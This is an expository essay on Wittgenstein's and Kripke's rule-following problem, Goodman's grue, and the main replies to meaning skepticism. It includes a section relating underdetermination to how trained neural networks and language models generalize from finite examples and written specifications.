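# Rule-following skepticism and how trained models generalize from finite instructions and examples

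## What is the problem with learning a rule from examples?

The rule-following problem in the philosophy of language and mind is to say what, if anything, makes one continuation of a rule correct when everything anyone has done with the rule so far fits many rules. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised it in his later work, and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in a 1982 book. It rests on underdetermination, the logical fact that a finite set of examples or instructions is consistent with several rules that differ on new cases. People who train neural networks face the same problem in practice. They supply a large but finite set of examples, often with a written description of the behavior they want, and the network then has to handle inputs that nobody foresaw.

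### A pupil learns to add 2

In section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a teacher training a pupil who has already mastered the natural numbers. When given an order of the form "+n", the pupil is supposed to write 0, n, 2n, 3n and so on, so for "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6. They do exercises, and the teacher tests him on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

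The teacher protests that the pupil should have added two, and tells him to look at how he began the series. The pupil is puzzled, because he thought this was what the teacher wanted. Or perhaps he points at the numbers and says, "But I went on in the same way."

The teacher cannot correct the pupil by pointing back at the earlier numbers, because they agree about all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 until they reach 1000, then 4 until they reach 2000, with the step growing by 2 at every further thousand. Every number he wrote during the exercises is right by that rule, and so is 1004. Telling him to do "the same" doesn't help either, since by his rule he is already doing the same thing, and the teacher would be changing course by writing 1002. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who, when someone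 points, naturally looks from the fingertip back towards the wrist.

In practice, a teacher could tell the pupil that 1002 comes after 1000, and he might then continue correctly, but this gives him only one more example. The rule "add 2 up to 1002, and 4 after that" fits the enlarged set of examples as well as his old rule fitted the original set.

The teacher might insist that the right step is the one he meant when he gave the order. Wittgenstein asks what this meaning consisted in, and whether the teacher also meant that the pupil should write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. The teacher can hardly have had every step in mind, since there are infinitely many. He may reply that he meant something general, that the pupil should always write the next number but one, and that all the steps follow from this. But he and the pupil disagree about what follows from it at 1000. Wittgenstein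 allows that the teacher knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 comes after 1000. He takes this to mean that the teacher would have answered "1002" if someone had asked him at the time. Wittgenstein compares this to saying that one would have jumped in if a man had fallen into the water.

In section 201 Wittgenstein states the general result as a paradox: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action can count as obeying the rule under some reading of it. Any action can then equally count as breaking the rule, so talk of obeying and breaking loses its point. Wittgenstein immediately adds that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, the idea that grasping a rule always means interpreting it.

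### One series, many formulas

The pupil's rule looks contrived, with its sudden change at 1000. It would be natural to think that the trouble comes from rules with breaks in them, and that a ban on such rules would remove it. Elementary algebra shows otherwise. Take the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious formula for the nth term is 2n, but the following formula fits just as well, whatever number c stands for:

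2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

When n is 1, 2, 3 or 4, one of the four brackets is zero, so only 2n remains. When n is 5, the brackets multiply to 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so the fifth term is 10 + 24c, which is 10 if c = 0 and 34 if c = 1.

| n | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 1/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 34 | 11 |
| 6 | 12 | 132 | 17 |
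| 7 | 14 | 374 | 29 |

We can make the fifth term any number v by setting c to (v − 10)/24. Each of these formulas applies to every n, with no separate clause for terms after a certain point.

Each new example rules out infinitely many rules, but infinitely many others still fit. If the teacher adds 10 as a fifth example, c has to be zero, which eliminates every rival in this family. But multiplying the added part by a further bracket, (n − 5), gives a new family that fits all five examples and has 12 + 120c as its sixth term. The same method works for a run of any length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses 13, 19, 20 as an example of a wrong way to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2", but a polynomial of degree seven yields all eight numbers in order.

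It is fair to say that 2n is the simplest formula and that nobody would seriously consider the others. Wittgenstein himself says that a series may have various algebraic readings without anyone having doubted which to follow or chosen among them. But the preference for simplicity and the habit of never thinking of the alternatives both come from the learner, not from the examples. A pupil with other habits could follow a different formula without contradicting any of the four numbers.

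### Quus

In Wittgenstein's story somebody else goes wrong, and the reader is on the teacher's side. Kripke, an American philosopher, turned the doubt on the person who is sure of the rule. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) he supposes that he has never added numbers as large as 57. The figure is arbitrary; any person has done only finitely many sums, so there is always some size of number that she has not reached. Now she meets the sum 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic tells her that, if she wants to use "plus" as she used it in the past, she ought to answer 5. Perhaps, the skeptic suggests, she never meant addition by "plus". Perhaps she meant another function, which Kripke calls quus:

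x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Both functions give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125, but quus gives 5, as it does unless both numbers are less than 57. All her earlier sums involved numbers below 57, so each answer she gave was both the correct sum and the correct "quum".

The skeptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but questions whether the speaker meant addition by "+". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which "125" can be correct. It is arithmetically correct if it is the sum of the two numbers, and metalinguistically correct if the speaker's sign "+" stands for addition. The skeptic questions only the second. The skeptic allows that she may recall everything she ever did or thought, but she still will not find an instruction to answer "125" to this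 sum, because she had never considered it. She had given herself, in Kripke's words, "only a finite number of examples". If she explains that to add is to count two heaps together, the skeptic can ask what she meant by "count".

The problem also arises for words that have nothing to do with numbers. Claudine Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of the word "table". Someone visits the Eiffel Tower for the first time and finds a table at its foot. All her past uses of the word fit the meaning table, but they also fit "tabair", which means any table not found at the Eiffel Tower or any chair found there.

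Kripke grants that the skeptic's suggestion is wild and surely false, but argues that if it is false, some fact about the speaker must make it false. Ted Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, puts the argument in two premises: no facts about me determine that my "+" means addition rather than quus, and if no facts determine it, then it is not true that I mean addition. The conclusion is meaning skepticism, the view that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means one thing and not another. Almost all the controversy is over which facts might determine what a speaker means, from mental images to dispositions to give certain answers. According to Verheggen, most of Kripke's early readers thought that Wittgenstein never held this view and was exposing a mistaken assumption behind the paradox. Later philosophers have mostly thought that the problem needs an answer, whether or not it is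 Wittgenstein's.

### Grue

Quus has an older relative. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the color word "grue". Fix some future time t. An object is grue if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined up to now is green. Every one of them is also grue, since people examined it before t and found it green. So the same stones support two predictions about an emerald that someone first digs up after t. If all emeralds are green, it will be green; if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. (No emerald has to change color for this. Some retellings, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, define grue so that a grue thing is green before t and blue afterwards, but Goodman's own definition concerns when people observe the stone.)

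An obvious objection is that "grue" is a fake property because its definition includes a date. Goodman answered that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" be the counterpart of grue, true of things that people observe before t and find blue and of other things that are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", which would mean grue if someone observes the thing before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman and his contemporary W. V. O. Quine both looked outside the examples for a way to choose between the rules. Goodman held that green is the property to project onto new cases because people have used "green" in successful predictions many times and "grue" never. He called this history of use entrenchment. Quine appealed to an inborn sense of which things resemble each other, which natural selection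 would have favored where it led to good predictions.

Grue and quus each agree with an ordinary concept on all past cases but differ from it on new ones. Ian Hacking's *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) examines how Goodman and Kripke use such concepts differently. Goodman asks why we should not predict that grass, which has been grue so far, will be grue in future. In his puzzle, we understand both "green" and "grue" but don't know how the grass will look. Kripke can use "grue" to ask what shows that I did not mean grue by "green" all along. If I did, I should now call the sky "green" and not the grass. We may know the colors of the sky and the grass perfectly well and still doubt what I meant by "green".

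The difference affects what would count as an answer. We can wait and see whether a given emerald is green or blue, even if Goodman can always construct a new predicate with a later date. Waiting doesn't settle Kripke's question in that way, because seeing what I later call the sky shows me what I say but leaves open whether it agrees with what I meant.

### Three questions

The puzzles so far mix three questions that need to be kept separate: what a learner will do next, which rule it has learned or means by its words, and what makes a continuation correct.

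A humdrum case shows how easily they separate. A schoolgirl who is adding 68 and 57 on paper always forgets to carry. She adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5, forgets the 1, adds 6 and 5, and gets 115. Her teacher has marked her homework for a month and can predict 115 with confidence. He will nevertheless say that she means addition by "+", because she tries to find sums and accepts the correction when he shows her the missing 1. And he will mark the answer wrong. A good prediction has told him neither what she means nor what she ought to have written. (Kripke's skeptic could devise a function for which 115 is right, and say that she meant that one. But then he would be raising the question of what she means, and her teacher's forecasts would be no use in answering it.)

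Observation can show what a learner will do, at least case by case. It is harder to tell which rule it has learned, since any finite record of behavior fits many rules. The pupil who writes 1004, 1008, 1012 has shown that he is not adding 2, but he may mean to add 4 up to 2000 or to add 4 forever. A third question is whether the learner's behavior is correct, which requires a standard that the behavior can fall short of. Kripke's challenge includes the last two questions as separate demands, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Constitution Demand and the Normativity Demand. Whatever fact the speaker cites has to make it the case that she meant plus and not quus, and it also has to show that she ought to answer "125", not just that she will.

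### How the questions arise for neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers give it an input and compute the loss, a measure of how far its output is from the one they want. An algorithm then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over an enormous number of examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are first trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. This long first stage is called pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which may be demonstrations of the behavior they want or the model's own answers with grades. Some developers add a stage between the two, called midtraining. Many also write a model specification, a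 document that sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Developers can train the model on the text of such a document, place it in the prompt, or use it as a guide when they write and grade examples.

Suppose that engineers train a network on sums in which both numbers are below 57. A network that computes addition and one that computes quus would give identical outputs on every training example, so their loss would also be identical. Yet a trained network will give some output when a user enters 68 + 57. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. In a network, this bias comes from how its parts connect, its initial weights, the details of the training algorithm, and, in fine-tuning, what the model learned in earlier training. A learner needs some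 inductive bias, because without one it would have no reason to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 rather than 34. Wittgenstein's pupil also has an inductive bias, but it differs from his teacher's.

A pharmacy might fine-tune an assistant on a few hundred conversations in which it declines to recommend a dose and refers the customer to a pharmacist. The conversations fit the rule "decline questions about doses", but they also fit "decline medical questions" and "decline whenever a wrong answer could hurt someone". These rules give different results when a customer asks what ibuprofen is for, or how to wire a plug. The pharmacy can write down which rule it wants, and this will often help, but the model still has to apply the written rule to new cases.

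A trained model's generalization is what it does on inputs that were not in its training data, and researchers call inputs out-of-distribution when they differ in kind from that data. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses Kripke's sum to argue that a model that has mastered the patterns in a finite sample of uses may behave correctly close to that sample, but that this does not guarantee that a word will keep its meaning far away from it. This is a sound warning about tests that resemble the training data, but it seems to me to need more to be a case against language models in particular, because Kripke aimed the argument at people, whose past uses of "plus" are finite too. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) does try to identify a difference between people and machines. It argues that a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic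 without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a place in a shared practice, where others can evaluate and correct what one does and ask for its justification. But people do evaluate and correct language models, in training and afterwards, so the argument depends largely on what counts as having a place in a practice.

Engineers can answer that a model continues correctly if it follows the intended reading, the rule that the people who gave the examples or instructions had in mind. That is the right standard for most purposes, and it means we can investigate by experiment whether training succeeded. But it assumes that those people had one rule in mind. The pharmacy staff may never have thought about ibuprofen or plugs when they chose their conversations, just as Kripke's speaker had never thought about 68 + 57.

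## What fact could make someone mean addition and not another function?

Kripke's skeptic lets the speaker who has answered 125 consult every fact about her behavior, mind and brain. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the early debate, pointed out that this makes the doubt unlike ordinary skepticism, which holds that our evidence falls short of the facts. Kripke's speaker has all the facts, so if she still cannot find one that makes her mean addition, the skeptic concludes that no such fact exists.

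A reply to the skeptic has to pick out addition as what the speaker meant, and show why she ought to answer "125" to "68 + 57". To meet the first condition, the reply must exclude every rival function and so settle the right answer for each of the infinitely many pairs of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition, because the extension of "+" is the full set of triples, such as 68, 57 and 125, that addition links. To meet the second condition, the reply must justify her answer, and a cause alone doesn't do that. For example, a hypnotist might have made her say "125" whenever she hears "68 + 57", which would explain her answer without justifying it.

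Kripke examines the candidate facts one at a time, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten. He attributes the argument to Wittgenstein and presents it as it struck him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorses neither the argument nor the solution that follows.

### Is meaning normative?

Almost everyone in the debate accepts the extensionality condition. The demand for justification is more contentious, because philosophers disagree about what sort of "ought" comes with meaning. Kripke says that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive". If the speaker means addition, it follows that she should answer 125, but not that she will. In 1989 Boghossian took this normativity to be "simply a new name for the familiar fact" that meaningful words have conditions of correct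 use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and to nothing else.

Several philosophers, including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, and Boghossian himself in a 2005 paper, have since criticized the idea that meaning is normative in any stronger sense. A packer's standard sorts eggs into large and small without implying that eggs ought to be large. In the same way, the meaning of a word may sort its uses into correct and incorrect without obliging anyone to prefer the correct ones. A father who calls a banana blue to make his daughter laugh has said something false, but he does not seem to have done anything wrong. Daniel Whiting, who defends the normativity of meaning, can allow for such cases because he holds that meaning forbids incorrect uses but that other considerations can override the prohibition.

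Kripke says that the speaker should answer 125 if she intends to accord with what she meant before, which suggests something weaker than an unconditional obligation. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, makes the same qualification, since the speaker is free to decide that yesterday's rule was not the best one for the sign and to adopt another. But natural facts also support conditional oughts. If it is raining and you want to stay dry, you should take an umbrella, but we don't conclude from this that rain is normative. Verheggen replies, in work from 2011 onwards, that such consequences are essential to facts about meaning, whereas natural facts have them only by accident.

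If the critics are right, a theory of meaning only has to distinguish correct uses from mistakes, but Kripke's view implies that a theory could do this perfectly and still leave something out.

### Images, feelings and senses

Kripke argues that the fact that makes a speaker mean addition could not be a distinctive feeling, known by introspection as a headache is. Even if she got a peculiar headache whenever she thought of the "+" sign, it would not help her work out whether to answer 125 or 5. A mental picture does not help either, because the patch of green that someone imagines when she hears "green" is equally a sample of grue.

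The German logician Gottlob Frege placed meanings outside the mind. On his view, the sign "+" has a sense, an abstract object that anyone can grasp, and this sense determines the addition function for all numbers. Kripke does not dispute that an abstract object could determine the function. But the speaker still has to grasp the sense of addition and not that of quaddition, the operation of taking the quum. Whatever is in her mind when she does so is finite, and the skeptic can ask why it counts as grasping one sense and not the other.

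### Dispositions

A more promising candidate is what the speaker would do. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Likewise, the speaker had never computed 68 + 57, but it was already true that she would answer 125. According to dispositionalism, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked for x + y, and to mean quus is to be disposed to give the quum. Unlike past behavior, this disposition excludes the original version of quus. Kripke raises three objections, concerning finitude, error and normativity.

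The finitude objection is that a person's dispositions, like her past sums, cover only finitely many cases. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she is not disposed to answer with their sum. The skeptic can therefore define a new function that agrees with addition for all pairs small enough for her to handle and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition.

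A dispositionalist may reply that a speaker would give the sum if she lived long enough and had a large enough brain. Kripke answers that we have no idea what would happen to someone whose brain had been stuffed with extra matter. She might go mad, or start to answer by a quus-like rule. We could stipulate that she keeps her intentions about "+" and gains the means to carry them out, but then we would be assuming what the theory was meant to explain.

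Boghossian, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, thought that Kripke asked for too much here. Nobody can say everything that would be true if molecules met the conditions of the ideal gas laws, yet we know that the volume of such a gas would vary inversely with the pressure on it. Blackburn argued that ordinary dispositions already cover situations that could never happen. A glass can be disposed to break against a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay before anyone could get it there. Similarly, Blackburn suggested, the speaker's dispositions may fix "the answer I would accept" for a huge sum as the answer she would reach by repeating, often enough, procedures she is disposed to use.

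Column addition shows the appeal of this idea. In each column the speaker faces one of a hundred pairs of digits, with or without a carried 1, so there are only two hundred cases. Her responses to those cases, applied column by column, yield a definite answer for numbers of any length, so she doesn't need a separate disposition for each sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that to use a procedure is already to follow a rule. The dispositionalist may say only that a speaker's responses conform to column addition, and they conform equally to a procedure that departs from it after a trillion columns. He could answer that her response to a 7 and a 5 doesn't depend on how many columns came before. But in a real person it does, because she gets tired, loses her place and eventually dies. The dispositionalist therefore has to set these things aside as interference, and it is not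 obvious that he may. Boghossian already recognized in 1989 that some idealizations are illegitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't make it able to overtake hares. At that time he thought it was up to Kripke to show that the idealizations about the speaker were illegitimate too.

By 2015 he had concluded that they were. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri with exactly the physical properties it has on Earth. But we may have to give the speaker a brain the size of the universe to imagine her answering one of the enormous sums. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say she therefore has the potential to become world champion. I find the comparison persuasive against the claim that she has one vast disposition to add. It is less decisive against the two hundred small dispositions, because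 she does have those, although using them in a very long calculation still requires some idealization.

### Mistakes

Error becomes a problem in long sums well before the numbers are too large for a human brain to handle. Suppose a careful adder gets one column in a thousand wrong. Her chance of getting ten thousand columns right in a row is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If she adds two numbers of ten thousand digits, she will almost certainly write down something other than their sum, but she still means addition, and her answer is a mistake.

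The schoolgirl who always forgets to carry is a simpler case. A dispositionalist who thinks her answers determine what she means has to say that she means some function other than addition, and that 115 is the correct answer to 68 + 57 by her own rule. Boghossian gives the example of calling certain horsey-looking cows "horse" on a dark night. If his word means whatever he is disposed to apply it to, it means "horse or cow", and he is right about the cows. More generally, if a speaker's dispositions determine what is correct, she cannot be disposed to make a mistake.

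The natural repair is to count only the dispositions that a speaker has in favorable conditions. The theory must then describe those conditions without mentioning what anyone means or believes, or it will be circular. One suggestion is that an answer is correct if it agrees with what the speaker's community is disposed to say. But a whole community can make the same mistake. Boghossian remarks that if one person mistakes a cow for a horse in bad light, 17,000 people like him may do the same. The theory would then have to say that the community's word "horse" means "horse or cow". Other philosophers have proposed that the favorable conditions are those in which the speaker learned the word, or those in which her mind works as evolution shaped it to work.

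Boghossian has a general argument against all such proposals. What people judge depends on what else they believe. Someone may take a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie because he thinks magpies look like that, because he thinks no other birds live nearby, or because the Pope told him so and he believes whatever the Pope says. Endlessly many sets of background beliefs could lead to the same error, and favorable conditions would have to exclude all of them. But to say in physical terms which beliefs a person lacks, we would already need a physical account of what gives a belief its content, which is what the dispositionalist set out to provide.

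Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) is an attempt to answer Kripke's objections. ("Kripkenstein" is a common nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke reads him.) As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents Warren's account, Jones means addition by "+" if he has a stable disposition to answer with the sum in nearly all normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing outside or inside Jones interferes with his general thinking. For example, he is not drunk or exhausted, and there is nothing strange in the air. His disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as he faces more questions. Jones can therefore make some mistakes and still mean addition.

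The encyclopedia's objection is that two sorts of people could fit this description. One means addition and answers correctly, while the other means a quus-like function and keeps giving the sum by mistake. To exclude the second sort for each of infinitely many functions, the account of normal situations would have to include that Jones means addition. This version of the objection seems too quick to me. Warren's theory is that to mean addition just is to give sums stably and with a clear head, so he can deny that the second sort of person exists.

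The critic would do better with someone we would all call clearheaded and consistently wrong. The schoolgirl looks like such a case. She is sober and awake, and her wrong answers persist despite practice. It might help to count her readiness to accept correction, since she agrees once her teacher shows her the missing 1. But people also give up right answers when a confident teacher tells them they are wrong. We would need to know which function she means before we could say which corrections should count.

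### From what she would say to what she should say

Kripke's third objection would remain even if a dispositionalist solved these problems. Facts about dispositions are facts about what the speaker would say, and Kripke wants to know what she ought to say. Blackburn rejected the finitude objection but agreed with this one. He thought dispositions can settle which function a person means, but not what it is to be faithful to a rule. Boghossian was less sure that anything is left to explain once the extension is right. He suggested that if we could describe a properly functioning mind without circularity, we might be able to say how the speaker would ideally respond, and that may be enough to explain what she ought to say.

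Paul Horwich, who defends a dispositional theory based on a community's use of words, derives the ought from general principles, such as that people ought to believe what is true. By that principle, people ought to believe that 68 + 57 is 125 because it is true. In the same way, a fact about how people use a word could have consequences for what someone should do, even though the fact itself contains no ought. If this is right, the normativity objection adds little to the problem of error, which is the problem dispositionalists most need to answer.

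Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, argues that the challenge applies to a speaker's past uses of the plus sign as well as new ones, although the example of 68 + 57 suggests that only new cases are in doubt. If no fact makes the speaker mean addition, then nothing made 22 the right answer to 12 + 10 either. A dispositionalist therefore has to account for all her uses of the sign, which Guardo argues makes the position much harder to defend.

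### A machine that adds

Someone might try to get around human limitations by appealing to a machine. The speaker could build a calculator and announce that by "+" she means whatever function it computes. Boredom doesn't affect the calculator, and anyone can open it and inspect its parts.

If someone points to an adding machine to show what she meant by "+", Kripke asks whether she is pointing to its program or to the physical object. The program is a list of symbols, and the skeptic can doubt what she meant by them just as he doubted what she meant by "+". Pointing to the physical object brings back the problems of the dispositional account, because a physical machine can take in only finitely many numbers. An eight-digit calculator cannot display the sum of 99,999,999 and 1, and its behavior below that limit fits addition and countless other functions.

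The machine can also break down. Suppose a worn contact makes it show 13 for 7 + 5. The owner says it has malfunctioned, because she built it to add. But another engineer could have wanted a device that shows 13 for 7 + 5, and used a worn contact to produce this result. For him, the same object would be working perfectly. Its physical structure explains why 13 appears, but whether 13 is a fault depends on what the designer intended. So the machine cannot be what makes the speaker's intention an intention to add, since we need her intention to determine which function the machine is supposed to compute. Wittgenstein made the related point in section 193 of the *Investigations* that when we think of a machine's movements as fixed in advance, we forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt.

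### Simplicity and naturalness

Kripke argues that simplicity can't establish that a speaker meant addition, even though quus has an extra clause and scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data. Simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses when there is a fact for them to be about. A detective may prefer a theory with one burglar to a theory with five, because some definite number of people broke in. The skeptic denies that there is any fact about whether the speaker meant plus or quus. An all-knowing being wouldn't need simplicity, since it could look at the facts directly, and according to the skeptic it would find none that distinguished the two.

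Kripke and Crispin Wright, another philosopher of language, also object that appealing to simplicity gets wrong how the speaker knows what she means. She usually just knows that 125 is the answer that fits, without surveying her past sums and inferring that addition explains them best.

David Lewis used a similar idea, naturalness, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He proposed that the perfectly natural properties, such as having unit charge, are those in which things really resemble each other, and that other properties are less natural the further they are from these. Lewis held that naturalness helps to determine what people mean. When their use of a word fits several properties, the more natural one is more eligible to be its meaning, so "green" means green and not grue. He allowed that adding is not perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it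 means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. This avoids Kripke's objection to simplicity, because Lewis treats the naturalness of addition as part of what makes it a fact that the speaker meant addition, not as evidence of some further fact about what she meant.

The proposal excludes quus only if several things are true. Naturalness cannot depend on which words we start with, yet Goodman's argument about "grue" and "bleen" has a counterpart for functions. Take quus*, which gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. A speaker brought up on quus and quus* could define addition as follows:

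x + y = x quus y, if x and y are both less than 57

x + y = x quus* y, otherwise

To her, addition is the function that looks disjunctive. Lewis must say she is wrong, because on his view the ranking of properties is a fact about the world, not about anyone's vocabulary. The ranking must also cover mathematical functions. Charge and mass have their place in it because of their role in the laws of nature, and Boghossian saw no obvious notion of naturalness that applies both to such properties and to functions on numbers. Addition must also rank above every rival that fits the speaker's use, including those that differ from it only for numbers that nobody will ever write down. And the ranking must affect what the speaker means even if she has never heard of it.

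The last assumption faces two further objections. According to Carla Merino-Rajme, even if naturalness picked out the right function, it would not show why the speaker is justified in answering 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that speakers normally have authority about what they mean, but nobody has special authority about which properties are natural. Lewis's defenders could reply that a speaker can know what she means without knowing what makes her words mean it. That seems reasonable, but her authority would still need another explanation.

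### Meaning as a basic fact

Each candidate so far has been a way to explain meaning in terms of something else. Non-reductionists reject that project. They hold that it is a fact about the speaker that she means addition, and that nobody can restate this fact in terms that don't already involve meaning or thought. Kripke discusses this view only briefly. He concedes that it may be irrefutable but calls it desperate, because it leaves the state of meaning addition a mystery. The state isn't a feeling, yet we are supposed to know when we are in it. It also has to be a finite state of a finite mind that somehow settles infinitely many cases.

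Wright (1984) answers the second point with an everyday example. A landowner can intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land without having thought of each possible trespasser, and there is no limit to the situations in which he would have to act on it. Nobody finds this mysterious, because we expect intentions to have general content, and meaning addition is no stranger in this respect. Boghossian calls the treatment of non-reductionism the greatest weakness in Kripke's argument. To infer that there is no meaning from the claim that meaning does not reduce to anything else, Kripke would need to show either that only reducible things are real or that there is something wrong with meaning in particular. Boghossian finds neither argument in the book.

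Even so, non-reductionism may not have explained anything. Wright accepted that non-reductionists must explain how people know, immediately and without evidence, what they mean. He later proposed that a person's best judgment about what she intends helps to determine what she intends, so it is no accident that her judgment is authoritative. Boghossian has raised a different worry, about how a rule guides anyone. If a speaker follows the rule for addition by inferring from it what to do, that inference also follows a rule, so it needs another inference, and so on. Alexander Miller replies that someone trained in a practice applies a rule without any intermediate step. That may be right, but it explains little about what the training has given that person, and Miller does not think that philosophers can say much more about it in other terms.

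Hannah Ginsborg takes a position between the two camps. Like the dispositionalists, she starts from how people are disposed to go on, but she adds that they take what they do to be appropriate. A small child who counts 36, 38, 40, 42 may insist that 42 comes after 40, even though she could not state a rule that requires it. Ginsborg calls this sense of appropriateness primitive normativity because, in her view, it does not rest on grasping a rule. On her account, to mean addition is, roughly, to be disposed to give certain answers and to take them to be the ones you ought to give.

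This meets the complaint that dispositions contain no "ought", but it is less clear that it selects addition. Wittgenstein's pupil thought that 1004 was the right way to go on, and he was as sincere as the teacher. Ginsborg can naturally say that he meant something else by the order. It is less natural to say this about the schoolgirl, who feels that 115 is the appropriate answer until someone corrects her. Nobody has a sense of what is appropriate for numbers too large to consider, so a critic can find quus-like alternatives that agree with every answer a speaker would ever take to be right. If Ginsborg excludes these by appealing to the underlying disposition, she too faces the problems of finitude and error.

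### Kripke's skeptical solution

All these replies are what Kripke calls straight solutions, because they try to show that the skeptic is mistaken. He attributes to Wittgenstein a skeptical solution, which accepts that the kind of fact the skeptic asked for does not exist but argues that ordinary talk of meaning never needed it. This approach follows David Hume, who gave up the idea of a necessary connection between individual causes and effects but went on speaking of causes.

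Kripke's Wittgenstein starts his solution by asking when people are entitled to assert the sentence "Jones means addition by '+'" and what use the practice of asserting it has, rather than what would make it true. They may assert it when Jones's answers to sums agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. If he keeps giving answers like 5 for 68 + 57, they stop saying that he means addition. The practice is useful because people rely on each other's words. A customer who asks a grocer for five red apples needs to know that the grocer will count and sort colors as she does.

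On this picture a person considered in isolation cannot be said to follow a rule. Suppose that Robinson Crusoe has lived alone since birth and has invented a sign for green. If he feels confident in applying it to a blue shell, nobody is there to disagree, so there is no circumstance in which anyone could say that he has got it wrong. (Kripke adds that we can still describe Crusoe as a rule-follower. When we do so, we take him into our community and apply our own tests to him.)

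The role of the community has attracted much criticism. Blackburn observes that a community's dispositions are as finite as one person's, and therefore fit addition and its rivals equally well. If whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, then whatever seems right to a community with nobody outside it is right too. Boghossian argues that the conditions for asserting that Jones means addition need not mention other people at all. We could be entitled to assert it when Jones has answered most of the questions he has faced with the sum. Kripke cannot object that this takes the word "sum" for granted, since he claims the right to use ordinary words such as "agreement" in his own account. And if Smith knows that he is drunk, he will want Jones's answers to match not his current answers but those he gives when he adds reliably, in which case the condition no longer needs to mention Smith.

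### Can there be no facts about meaning?

A more serious charge is that the solution is incoherent. Boghossian first considers the view that all statements of the form "this sentence means that p" are false, as statements about witches are. If so, no sentence means anything. But a sentence without meaning can't be false, so the view contradicts itself. Kripke's Wittgenstein avoids this by saying that statements about meaning are not meant to describe facts, a position known as non-factualism.

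Boghossian argues that this fails too. Whether "snow is white" is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about what sentences mean, there are no facts about whether any sentence is true, even one that isn't about meaning. But non-factualism about any subject treats truth as a real property that some meaningful statements cannot have. A non-factualist about ethics, for example, says that "stealing is wrong" is meaningful but not the kind of statement that can be true. If truth is a real property, there are facts about which sentences have it. Non-factualism about meaning therefore assumes that there are facts about truth while implying that there are none.

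Blackburn's reading of Wittgenstein suggests a way to avoid the problem, though it gives up the non-factualism. Wittgenstein seems to have held that calling a statement true, or a fact, is only asserting it again. Anyone willing to say that Jones means addition can then say it is a fact that he does. On this view Wittgenstein has no reason to deny that there are facts about meaning, and Blackburn thinks the resulting position should not be called skeptical.

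Hattiangadi similarly argues that Allan Gibbard's account is incoherent. In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), Gibbard explained statements about meaning by the plans they express. In ethics, this kind of account holds that "stealing is wrong" expresses a state of mind, such as a plan not to steal, and does not report a moral fact. The explanation works only if the plan has a definite content, but in the case of meaning, content is what is in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" He may be expressing a plan to write a fugue, but everything about him may also fit a plan to write a fugue before some future date and a novel afterwards. If there are no facts about content, nothing determines which plan he has.

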